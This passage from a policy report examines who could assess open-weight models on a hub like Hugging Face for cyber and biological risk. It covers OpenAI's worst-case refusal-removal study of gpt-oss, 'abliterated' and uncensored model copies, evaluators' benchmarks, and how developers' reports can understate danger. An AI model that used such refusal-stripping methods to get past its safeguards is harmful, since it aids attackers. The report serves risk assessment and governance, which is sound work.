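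Someone deciding whether to host GLM-5.2 couldn't tell from CAISI's assessment whether the model's answers to the sensitive questions were correct, or whether it gives better biological help than the open-weight models already online. That comparison matters most for judging added risk. CAISI didn't test a version with the safeguards removed, and it says its results are only a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. The published tests of GLM-5.2's abilities include general science exams, where it came close to the leading American models. They don't cover practical work with pathogens, though CAISI may have run such a test without publishing it.

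Those gaps look fairly easy to narrow. CAISI had already downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and was running them on its own servers. It could have removed the model's refusals, run the VCT and a similar test on human pathogens, and asked a few virologists to mark a sample of the answers it had already collected. That would still not have measured uplift, but it would have let a hub compare the model with others.

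The compliance result is still useful to a hub, because many people who download a model will never alter it, and some of them will ask careless or malicious questions. But its scope is narrower than that of a capability review.

### Who has the skills and the permission

Biosecurity groups are the obvious candidates. SecureBio has virologists, machine learning researchers, software engineers and policy staff on one team, which tripled in size in 2025 (Mueller and Donoughe 2026, *2025 in Review*). Its tests go beyond the VCT, and its questions for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 included troubleshooting work with agents that could serve as weapons. A hub could consult its free public dashboard of scores for models from nine companies, but an upload from an unknown developer wouldn't be on it. Active Site has the rarer experience of running a large laboratory trial.

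Defence and public-health laboratories have high-containment facilities, vetted staff and legal permission to handle dangerous pathogens, which private groups mostly lack. Some have also begun to study AI. Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a pilot trial with ten employees who had never done laboratory work. But these institutions answer to governments. A hub that asked one for help might get a yes-or-no verdict on a model with the reasons classified, and would then struggle to explain its decision to the developer.

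Some large developers have strong biology teams. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, names eight biological and chemical tests, from virology troubleshooting to predicting how proteins behave. But OpenAI also uses outside experts. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test OpenAI made in which the model has to predict the results of 21 experiments by seven academics. The results are unpublished, so the model can't have seen them in training. OpenAI also relied on an outside company, Sequitur Research, to measure how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out alone. If a company of OpenAI's size needs outside help with these tests, a hub should expect to need it too.

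All of these tests are for language models. Hubs also host specialised models that work with proteins or genomes, and judging those would take a further set of experts.

### What a hub would need to hire or borrow

A hub probably couldn't build this capacity itself reasonably quickly. METR says that the main barrier to more trials is a shortage of skilled people, especially those who can organise one, and a hub would compete for them with developers and governments. It could sensibly hire one or two people with a background in virology and biosecurity. They would commission the tests rather than write them, notice when a score covers only the text questions or counts only refusals, and tell the hub when the evidence is too weak to support a decision. The hub's engineers could run the automated tests under their direction.

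The hub would have to rely on others for the question sets, the virologists who mark longer answers, and any laboratory work. It would also have to keep the questions secret. A leak would spread hazardous material and spoil the test, because later models may train on the answers. The second problem already affects ordinary benchmarks. Some participants in Zhang and colleagues' study found questions from two public tests posted online in full, and the researchers ended their work on one of those tests early. For the confidential tests, they used code names and had participants agree not to share the questions.

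A hub would need much stricter controls than that. It would have to vet the staff who see the material, log every use, and run the tests on machines with no outside connection. The model's replies need the same protection as the questions, because the evaluator tests a copy with its safeguards removed, and a correct answer from that copy is what the hub is trying to keep from spreading. The copy itself must also be kept secure.

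A simpler arrangement is for the hub to send the weights to SecureBio or a government laboratory and never receive the test questions. Sharing the weights early exposes little because the developer wants to publish them anyway, whereas each additional organisation that holds the questions could leak them. The hub would receive a score, a comparison with models already online and a written judgement.

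A hub would still have to decide how much of its test results to publish. If it rejected a model for its skill with pathogens, it would show people who might misuse the model which one to look for. Before publishing its trial, Active Site had a board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weigh the dangers of doing so.

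## Developers reporting on their own models

A developer could do much of the cyber and biology testing that a hub would otherwise have to do. It has the weights before anyone else, the hardware to run them, and staff who already test each new model on many benchmarks to advertise the scores. It also knows what it left out of the training data. If it finds a dangerous ability early enough, it can change the training, whereas a hub can only accept or refuse the finished model.

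Developers have a conflict of interest in judging their own models because they want to release them. A hub that used developers as its evaluators would depend on what they publish about their own tests, usually in a model card (the documentation page for an upload). Some of these reports are very thorough, and many are nearly blank.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

The most thorough self-report on an open-weight model is still OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published in August 2025 when the company released gpt-oss. Its researchers wanted to know how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model. They assumed an attacker with machine learning expertise, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who still couldn't have built such a model from scratch. They then played that attacker, using OpenAI's best in-house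 training methods. Very few outsiders could have done the same, which is probably the best argument for letting developers do this work.

OpenAI researchers first trained the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests. This brought its refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without making it noticeably worse at other things. They then trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, and kept all the altered copies private. For comparison, they used three open-weight models from Chinese developers and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High", the level at which it considers a model dangerous enough to need special safeguards. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

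The biology training raised scores a lot, partly because the model stopped refusing. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the released version scored about zero because it always refused, while the biology-trained copy beat the human expert baseline of roughly 20%. The trained copy did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored slightly higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 and beat a DeepSeek model by three to five points.

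By contrast, the extra training made little difference to the hacking results, because the released model had never refused these tasks and there were no refusals to remove. On OpenAI's simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures occurred because the model wasted time on slow commands or abandoned approaches that were working, and had little to do with security knowledge. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but probably not on a live system, where someone might notice.

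OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered copies didn't reach High in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OpenAI expected the release to add little risk in biology because another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most tests.

The study includes a result unfavorable to OpenAI. As a precaution, the company had cut several of gpt-oss's biology training datasets by about half. When its researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets, they found no substantial difference in biology. An outsider couldn't have run that comparison, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have left it out.

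The researchers also listed reasons why they might have underestimated the danger. Their training sets were small, and the model had only basic tools. They hadn't retrained the rival models, so they understated their abilities, though that error exaggerates how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any one of them standing out.

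### What the outside reviewers could and couldn't see

OpenAI asked outsiders, including METR, to review the method before running the final experiments. METR received an early draft of the study, a description of the training data and transcripts from a trial run on o4-mini (METR, 2025). OpenAI would only consider recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it didn't ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

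METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI says it adopted nine. Some of them clearly improved the work. For example, METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can find errors in protocols. An earlier version had overestimated performance, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version.

METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for a High rating. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so its rating below High seemed to depend largely on ProtocolQA. When METR asked what score would make a model High, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but didn't share them or the reasoning behind them. This weakens the study's main comparison, because OpenAI offered reassurance about gpt-oss largely by showing it was no better than o3, and nobody outside the company can check why o3 was acceptable.

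METR published its account in October, after OpenAI had released the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says that these terms didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft study and the published one. A hub that received a report like this on the day of upload would have had more evidence than any other developer has offered, but would still have had to take the pass mark on trust.

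### What other developers publish

Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, one from each developer. Six developers mentioned keeping harmful material out of the training data, some in just a sentence or two. No developer except OpenAI reported a test like the one for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues caution that developers may do more than they report, but a hub can only act on the information it receives.

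A more recent example is Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. Z.ai published no results on the model's hacking ability, safeguards or agent security (how well a model resists hostile instructions hidden in the material it reads). It did advertise the model's coding ability, which it placed roughly between those of two recent Claude models. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than an older Claude on a private software test that it can't have seen in training. Z.ai's claim may still have been accurate, since it concerned standard public benchmarks. But a hub relying on Z.ai would have had a favourable account of the model's commercial strengths and no information about its potential for harm.

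Z.ai published more about its next model two months later. It had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find security flaws, and it delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. Z.ai also published the model's scores on ExploitBench and CyberGym, another cyber benchmark, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

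Z.ai went further in a November 2026 document written with the safety organisation Concordia AI. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say that worst-case tests, in which a model is retrained for harm, are necessary before an open release. They also want lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. They cite the GLM-5.3 release as a good example of staged access, but they don't say whether anyone tested a copy that had been retrained for harm.

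Most models on a hub come from much smaller developers, and their documentation is thinner. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS*, examined 456,545 ready-to-use models on Hugging Face as of June 2024. Individuals had uploaded about 88% of them. Developers had reported evaluation results for about 15.9% of all the models, and 2.2% had a risks and limitations section with real content.

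Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, and 376 (75.2%) had fields about safety. This share is not directly comparable with the 2.2% from Chakraborti and colleagues, who covered almost everything on the site and excluded placeholder text. Chae and colleagues searched only the most popular models' cards for safety-related words. They found words from the category that includes chemical and biological weapons on 256 cards, but a card can mention a danger without its developer having tested for it. The safety sections often gave general warnings that a model might produce harmful content, without naming a test or the conditions under which the model failed.

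Chae and colleagues found practically no relationship between a model's downloads and the depth of its documentation, which depended mostly on who had made the model. Competition may even make documentation worse. Among 789 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, Chakraborti and colleagues found that the odds of documenting risks fell by about 53% for each standard step up in accuracy. Those models had public training data and mostly didn't come from frontier companies, so the finding is weak evidence about a company like Z.ai. Still, the two studies suggest that a hub shouldn't expect better safety reports just because a model is popular or scores well.

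### How an honest report can mislead

A developer can give a hub the wrong impression without publishing anything false. The easiest way is to test only the version of a model that refuses harmful requests. For gpt-oss, that would have meant reporting a score of about zero on the long biology questions. According to Tse and colleagues, the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without its safeguards widens as models grow, so such tests will become more misleading over time.

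Weak elicitation is harder to notice. A developer has a strong incentive to find the best prompt and settings for a coding test whose score it will advertise, but little incentive to make the same effort on a test of attack ability. Even on ordinary mathematics tests, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. A developer that ran its hazard tests with default settings could truthfully report scores that were too low.

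Other reports are too vague to check. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) collected examples from 2024 models in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*. Meta's public account of its weapons tests on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, amounted to one sentence: "We have not detected a meaningful uplift in malicious actor abilities". Readers couldn't tell whether Meta had tested the model with or without its safeguards. In its cyber tests, Meta described some models as running "without guardrails", yet they still refused some requests. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models without saying how often that version refused.

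### Results before and after safeguards

Bowen and colleagues propose that developers test and report on each model twice, once in a version that doesn't refuse and once with all its safeguards in place. They think companies should at least share the details with government bodies when publishing them would be dangerous. The two results together give four cases:

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | Closed service | Downloadable weights |
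|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe | Probably safe |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe, but needs better safeguards before a stronger model | May be safe, with the same warning |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | May be safe with restrictions | Unsafe |
| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Unsafe until safeguards improve | Unsafe |

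The first column almost entirely determines the last, so a hub mainly needs the test without safeguards. Developers of open-weight models usually leave that test out.

Even that test doesn't cover the worst case, because it leaves out further training. But OpenAI found that most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from the web browser, and that further training in hacking achieved little. The finding covers only one model from 2025, which had already been through a lot of general training, but it suggests that a developer without OpenAI's resources could find much of the danger fairly cheaply by removing the refusals, adding a search tool and running the tests again. A hub could reasonably ask for that much from any company that can train a leading model.

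### What outsiders can add on Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes Community Evals, a system for collecting test scores that the platform launched in February 2026. The owner of a benchmark registers it, and each model's scores then appear on the model's page and the benchmark's leaderboard. Anyone can submit a score for anyone else's model through a pull request, a proposed change that the model's owner can accept or reject. These scores carry a "community" badge while the request is open. A researcher who doubts a developer's figure can therefore post a different one next to it, with a link to the logs.

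However, model owners can close these requests or hide the results, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Introduces Community Evals for Transparent Model Benchmarking*. That may be sensible for a disputed mathematics score, but it would be a poor rule for safety scores because the owner has the most reason to hide a bad one.

The system also wasn't built for reporting dangerous abilities. The first benchmarks, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and HLE, test general knowledge and reasoning. An entry must give the benchmark, the task and the score, but the date, the evidence and notes on the setup are optional. No separate field records whether someone had removed the model's refusals. To register a benchmark, its owner has to put the test data in a repository on the site. ExploitBench could be registered this way because its code is already public, but SecureBio could hardly upload its virology questions.

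A "verified" badge means different things on different sites. On Hugging Face, it means that the test ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with a standard testing program. EvalEval, which runs a separate catalogue of evaluation results, also has a verified mark. According to its *Get a verified checkmark*, the mark confirms that the numbers came from the organisation's own account, so a developer could earn it with a badly run test.

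### What a hub could check cheaply

The easiest check is to reject reports with blank fields. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* advises uploaders to share benchmark results and document limitations, and suggests restricting access to models with dual-use concerns, but it doesn't recommend any test of misuse. A hub could require the developer of a leading model to state which version it tested, which cyber and biology tests it ran, how many attempts and what budget it allowed, and what score would have stopped the release. "Not tested" would be acceptable, because the hub could then send the model to someone else for testing. GLM-5.2's developer would have answered "not tested" for cyber or left the field blank.

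A program can catch the laziest answers. Chakraborti and colleagues used pattern matching to find cards that still contained template text such as "More information needed". But a program can't catch a fluent paragraph that means nothing, and Chae and colleagues acknowledge that compulsory disclosures in other fields, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone. Their proposed safety card prioritizes information about where a model came from and makes safety benchmarks optional. That would help a hub trace altered copies, but a capability review needs compulsory test results. The requirement should probably apply only to original models near the open-weight frontier, since hobbyists upload most of the rest and couldn't meet it.

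Logs take more work to check than a score, but they can show why a run failed. A hub's engineers could search them for runs that ended in a refusal, a crash or an exhausted budget, and count how many of the model's failures were real. For biology, it would be safer for SecureBio or a similar group to read the logs and report the counts.

The best way to check a developer's reported scores is to rerun a sample of the tests. CAISI did this with GLM-5.2, reproducing Z.ai's results on a science test and a mathematics test. It did so to check that its own setup worked, but the match also supports Z.ai's figures. Rerunning tests this way requires the developer to disclose its settings. Z.ai tells users on the model card for *GLM-5.3* to leave the model's reasoning effort at its maximum when they reproduce benchmark scores, and gives the length limits it used for one of the tests. Ordinary engineers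 could follow such instructions. Comparing results from different developers would still be awkward, because evaluators store them in incompatible formats across papers, blog posts and leaderboards. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) proposes a common format.

A successful rerun of a mathematics test is little evidence that the developer reported its hazard results accurately, so the hub should choose its sample from the hazard tests whose questions are public. Those reruns would use the released model, but the most important results in a study like OpenAI's come from copies that the developer trained to be dangerous and kept private. Sending such a copy to the hub would create another chance for it to leak. The hub could instead trust the developer's figures for those copies or have another team remove the safeguards from the released model and retrain it.

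## Reviews by the hub's own staff

A hub's staff are the only candidates who receive every file at upload and can refuse to publish it or take it down the same day. Hugging Face already employs people who remove uploads, but they mostly judge what an upload is for. A capability review would be more than a modest extension of that work, because reviewers would have to measure what a model can do.

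### What the staff do now

The clause in Hugging Face's content policy closest to cyber risk bans content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code, according to *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, a page from ConductAtlas, which archives platforms' terms. Uploaders must also take steps beforehand to reduce the risk that a model could produce child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*. That duty is probably the closest the policy comes to requiring a check before publication, but it falls on the uploader and concerns two kinds of material, not abilities such as hacking.

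Staff rely heavily on reports. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that anyone can report a repository for an ethical or legal problem, which opens a public discussion. Staff also act on private reports. In *Illegal or restricted content*, the staff member no-mad told an app's owner that staff had flagged the app and would reinstate it once the owner removed the offending material or added guardrails. Public reports work well enough for a broken file or a disputed licence, but publicly reporting that a model gives unusually good advice about pathogens would advertise the model.

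If staff find a violation, they can remove the content or suspend the account. The uploader can complain to the company or go to a certified outside body that settles disputes. Hugging Face also reserves the right to moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances, so it could probably refuse a model for its measured abilities without changing its rules.

Some models are gated, meaning users have to accept conditions or ask for access before downloading them. Gates are easy to get around. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) points out that people who re-upload a model don't necessarily impose the original developer's access requirements.

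Hugging Face works with the company Protect AI on its automatic malware scans, and users can see the results before they download, according to *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. These scans look for hostile code, but a model's weights are only numbers, which do nothing until someone loads them into a program and types a request. A model that can write a working exploit will therefore pass if its file hides no hostile code. So will a model stripped of its safeguards, because removing the refusals changes some of the numbers and adds no code.

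### Where the rules came from

In 2022, Hugging Face had no content policy that covered its first well-known case. The researcher Yannic Kilcher had trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from an extremist message board, used it to post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale describe how the company's small staff worked out a response in public. Three days after the upload, chief executive Clément Delangue criticised the project but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added disclaimers and disabled the features that let visitors run it with a click. The staff eventually blocked all access.

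Hugging Face updated its policy in June 2023. It said in *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) that staff from several teams had drafted new rules based on consent, meaning people's agreement to what they see and to how others represent them. It wanted users and uploaders to settle conflicts themselves, with staff stepping in only when necessary. Consent is a good basis for rules about fake sexual images of real people, but it gives staff little guidance on a model that can write exploits, because the eventual victims have no connection to the upload.

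Gorwa and Veale also studied GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, which had to decide how to handle hacking tools long before it hosted AI models. GitHub now allows material that is useful to both attackers and defenders, assumes good intentions, and restricts an item only in rare cases of very widespread abuse. That rule makes sense for an exploit aimed at one flaw, because the exploit loses much of its value once the software's maker fixes it. A capable model can still be used against other flaws, and thousands of people may have a copy by the time abuse is widespread.

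Their other case was Civitai, a hub for image-generating models with a persistent problem of sexual images made without consent. After Civitai tightened its policy in April 2025, models built for harmful services moved quickly to CivArchive, a less moderated site, according to *Monet* (2026). Other users organised on the chat service Discord to re-upload banned models of real people to Hugging Face, some using software that uploaded in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Hugging Face didn't answer questions about whether it would moderate the models.

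Removal may still do some good. GitHub (2024) argued that anything posted online is obscure by default, and that platforms largely determine how many people find it. But *Monet* found that harmful image models had more downloads on average at CivArchive than at the other hubs it compared, so a popular model doesn't necessarily become obscure when a large hub removes it.

### Judging a model by its label

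Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported for the news site Transformer that the platform held more than 6,500 models tagged as "abliterated", uncensored or "heretic" in July 2026. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* counted 12,360 repositories, partly because it used a wider search that included Chinese and Japanese terms and everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. An AI classifier rejected about 30% of the 17,727 candidates from that search. Some of the rejected candidates were found through their uploader and not through a keyword, but staff who removed models by keyword alone would still make many mistakes.

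In early October, Hugging Face took down an altered copy of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 that its uploader had marketed for offensive cyber use. The same uploader still offered another stripped copy, under a title that didn't mention attacks, to anyone who accepted some conditions. Other people's models marketed for hacking also stayed up, including one whose creators claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. The company didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one and left the others. Perhaps people reported only that page, which would fit a system that depends on reports, but this is a guess.

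A policy based on intended purpose can settle some of these cases. If an uploader advertises a model for breaking into computers, staff without security training can read the page and remove the model without running it. Hugging Face could apply its existing clause to every such model it finds. This would cost little and hinder the least skilled attackers, who depend on finding a ready-made model with a clear description.

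Staff who judge a model by the text on its page are relying on a description that the uploader writes and can strip of incriminating words. Uploaders already manipulate this text for their own purposes. *Monet* found that some developers of image models paste long, incoherent paragraphs of sensitive keywords into their model cards, so that if a rival copies the page to a strictly moderated site, the keywords trigger the copy's removal.

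A model's label is better evidence of whether it will answer unsafe requests than of how much its answers would help. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* put 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. There were exceptions, such as an unmodified DeepSeek model that complied with 39%. Size made little difference to compliance, and some modified models with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) complied as often as models with 70 billion. Larger models usually give more knowledgeable answers, so two models with the same label and compliance rate could differ greatly in how much they help.

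Judging the risk of a stripped copy, one whose safety restrictions have been removed, requires measuring what the model can do. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in September 2026, in which GLM-5.3 wrote successful exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safety restrictions. A stripped copy of GLM-5.3 is much more serious than a stripped copy of a small model from 2023, though both might carry the tag "uncensored".

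A purpose-based rule is even harder to apply to the original GLM-5.3. Z.ai trained it to find security flaws, which is useful to defenders, but the stripped copies get their ability from it. Taken literally, the ban on content that attempts to generate malicious code might cover any model that programs well, including most of the best ones on the site. Staff therefore have to interpret the ban as depending on intent, and an established developer's intent will nearly always look legitimate. Only a test of the model's abilities would give them grounds to hold the original back.

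### Why defenders want models that don't refuse

Hugging Face also ran into refusals in July 2026, when its staff tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the OpenAI models' break-in to its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that commercial models rejected the material because their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead, which also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready before they need one, and added that it wasn't arguing against safety measures on hosted models.

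It used Z.ai's original release, according to that account, so the episode is better evidence for open weights than for stripping refusals. Abliteration.ai, a startup that sells access to altered versions of models such as GLM-5.3, argues for stripped models. Its co-founder says defenders have to reproduce attackers' behaviour to move quickly, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. The company profits from this argument, but testing a network against realistic attacks is an ordinary part of security work. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the process merely turns a model into an "answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped establish the technique, said he felt "a bit torn".

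Ordinary software depends on these models as well. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* found 1,643 projects on GitHub that integrate, recommend or default to one. A ban on every stripped model would break some of these projects, and many of them presumably have nothing to do with crime.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, replies that although determined criminals can strip a model themselves, offering it ready-made to everyone is a different matter. That seems right for the strongest models. Gating them would meet most of the defenders' needs, since a security team can usually wait a day for approval, but someone would have to check applicants and remove ungated copies. Staff couldn't do that for 12,000 repositories, so they would need to know which few models are capable enough to justify the work.

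### Who the staff are

Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published the size or professional background of its trust-and-safety team. The closest figure comes from a community page, Hugging Face's *Trust and Safety*, which listed three members in about April 2025 but isn't an official headcount. A separate page for moderation staff gives no number. An older job advertisement, still on a recruitment site, sought a Trust & Safety Lead to work with the legal team and the Machine Learning & Society team. The company says in its *Policy docs* that its policy work draws on researchers, lawyers and machine learning engineers.

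This limited evidence suggests a small team with backgrounds in law, ethics and engineering. Hugging Face's engineers could probably run the public cyber benchmarks, remove a model's refusals and retrain it. The people who reconstructed the July attack from its logs, with help from outside forensic specialists, also have some of the skill needed to interpret a model's partial success on a cyber range. The company may employ virologists, but there is no public evidence that it does. It would need the one or two biosecurity specialists discussed earlier, and would still depend on outsiders for the questions.

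A small team could at least concentrate on the most downloaded uploads. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* studied 8,608 repositories published by 1,303 accounts. Five of those accounts received about 61% of the downloads, and 20 received about 86%. These figures date from September 2025 and count repeat downloads by the same person, but they suggest that staff could cover most downloads by watching a few dozen accounts, and could trace those uploads to the few original models that need a full review. An outside evaluator would need the hub's cooperation to do this as quickly.

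Facilities for testing models safely would take more work. The July intrusion began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of Hugging Face's processing machines, and from there the attacker reached several internal clusters. Running a model instructed to hack would be more dangerous than processing a dataset, so Hugging Face would have to isolate the model much more strictly.

### Nvidia as the owner of the judge

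Lack of independence is the hardest weakness to fix. As of early December 2026, Nvidia expected to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027. In October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a key route for distributing AI, and whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt its rivals, according to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*.

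A capability review would make the second concern more serious. Staff with the power to hold a model back for safety reasons could also delay a competitor's release or approve one of Nvidia's own too easily. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a decision was fair, since much of the evidence on biology has to stay secret. Nvidia is in talks with Reflection AI, a developer of open models that it already backs, about a takeover or a larger investment. Its employees could then be judging the work of another developer that Nvidia owns or has a larger stake in.

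Nvidia probably has a commercial interest in leniency towards all developers, because it sells the chips that people use to run these models. Huang, its chief executive, recently co-signed an open letter on the importance of open weights to the AI economy. He has also promised that Hugging Face will keep supporting open-weight models from every developer and won't require Nvidia hardware. That promise gives rivals some protection against favouritism, but it would also make it awkward for the staff to turn a model away.

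The staff could still judge honestly, and a hub without Nvidia would also have reasons to welcome popular uploads. Hugging Face could reduce the problem by publishing its thresholds in advance, sending all models from Nvidia and companies Nvidia backs to an outside evaluator, and letting developers appeal to someone outside Hugging Face. The dispute bodies that its policy already mentions could hear these appeals, but they would need access to the same scarce experts.

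### What Hugging Face says about openness

In 2024 comments to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, Hugging Face argued that the risks of open-weight models are in most cases broadly similar to those of other software and depend on how people use them. It made an exception for models designed specifically for harm, which it compared to malware and said platforms should moderate. For generally useful models that somebody might adapt for harm, it preferred precautions during development, such as limiting dangerous material in the training data.

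Hugging Face favors openness partly for practical reasons. Training a large model costs so much that most researchers can study one only if a developer shares the weights, and a wider range of people will notice more of its faults. Hugging Face also argued that a platform can respond to problems by posting warnings, steering users to safer models, restricting access to a model or removing it. A company that has built a popular product on a closed model may be reluctant to withdraw it.

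Some of Hugging Face's 2024 argument is now dated. The company wrote that models with realistic output often cost more to use than human labour. It also listed conditions under which open weights could be riskier than a closed service, including that filters can easily detect malicious content and that users can't easily get around the safeguards. In July 2026 commercial filters blocked Hugging Face's own investigators, so the filters can now detect at least some attack material, even if they can't identify who is sending it. By the company's own criteria, this strengthens the case for reviewing the strongest open-weight models.

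Hugging Face prefers to deal with doubtful models case by case and in the open. Its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* accepts that a host can amplify harm, and says the company analyses the tensions in each context through discussion across the company and with its users. Community discussion can work well for a biased or badly documented model, since many people can see the fault and talking about it is harmless. But few users could judge a model's advice on growing viruses, and those who could shouldn't discuss it on a public page. The discussion would also start only after people had begun downloading the model.

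In its 2024 comments, Hugging Face also told the agency that access to models should go to those best placed to find their risks, particularly third-party organisations with no direct relationship or conflict of interest with the developer. It suggested that an independent organisation could decide who gets access to a gated model. Once Nvidia owns the platform, Hugging Face's staff won't be independent in this sense when they review models from Nvidia, the platform's largest contributor.

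## Independent evaluators

Several organisations outside government test models they didn't build, and the largest developers already use some of them before a release. A hub could ask any of them to review an upload. But each covers only part of a capability review, and they have mostly tested open-weight models after their public release.

### What each organisation can test

| Evaluator | Type | Main subject |
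|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | How much a model can do by itself, especially in software and AI research |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Virology and other biology that could serve weapons |
| Irregular | Company | Cyberattack skills, from single tasks to whole attacks |
| SaferAI | Nonprofit | Ability and refusals in cyber and biology |
| Gray Swan | Company | When AI agents refuse harmful tasks |
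| FAR.AI | Nonprofit | Ways around a model's safeguards |

A hub would get most of what it needs from SecureBio and Irregular. METR's tests are broader but have some relevance to cyber risk. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI agents can finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. The agents did much worse when they needed stealth or had to anticipate an opponent. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at large scale, which a hub's engineers could use.

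Gray Swan and FAR.AI would help a hub less, because they concentrate on refusals. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026), a paper largely from Gray Swan, argues that existing cyber tests measure an agent's skill but neglect the question of when it should refuse. That gap matters for a company that runs a closed service, but on a hub, users can train the refusals away.

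Consultancies also want this work. Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for its clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, says in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) that many evaluations don't measure how often a model writes vulnerable software or how much its answers vary. Those are mainly a customer's concerns, while a hub has to think about the people a customer might attack.

The evaluators also differ in their funding. METR depends on donors and says it takes no funding from frontier developers, according to Curi. Irregular is a company whose clients include developers such as Meta, so it has a commercial reason to keep them happy, though it would also lose business if it became known for missing dangerous abilities.

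### Irregular's and SaferAI's tests of open-weight models

Irregular has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models on similar sets of tasks, so a hub can see how quickly the models are improving. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) describes three sets. Atomic Tasks are short technical problems. CyScenarioBench consists of multi-stage attacks in which the model must use what it gained at one stage to reach the next. In FrontierCyber, the model has an open-ended goal and looks for new flaws in real software.

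Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did best on the short problems, including three that required several steps and a change of approach when the first attempt failed. It completed none of the multi-stage scenarios. It often surveyed the network or got through an early stage, then failed to build on that progress. It also solved nothing on FrontierCyber. Irregular concluded that the model was roughly as capable at cyber tasks as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but less reliable, and that its main weakness was a lack of persistence over a long attack.

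Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete one of these scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Through the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored zero on them, and closed models began to succeed in early 2026.

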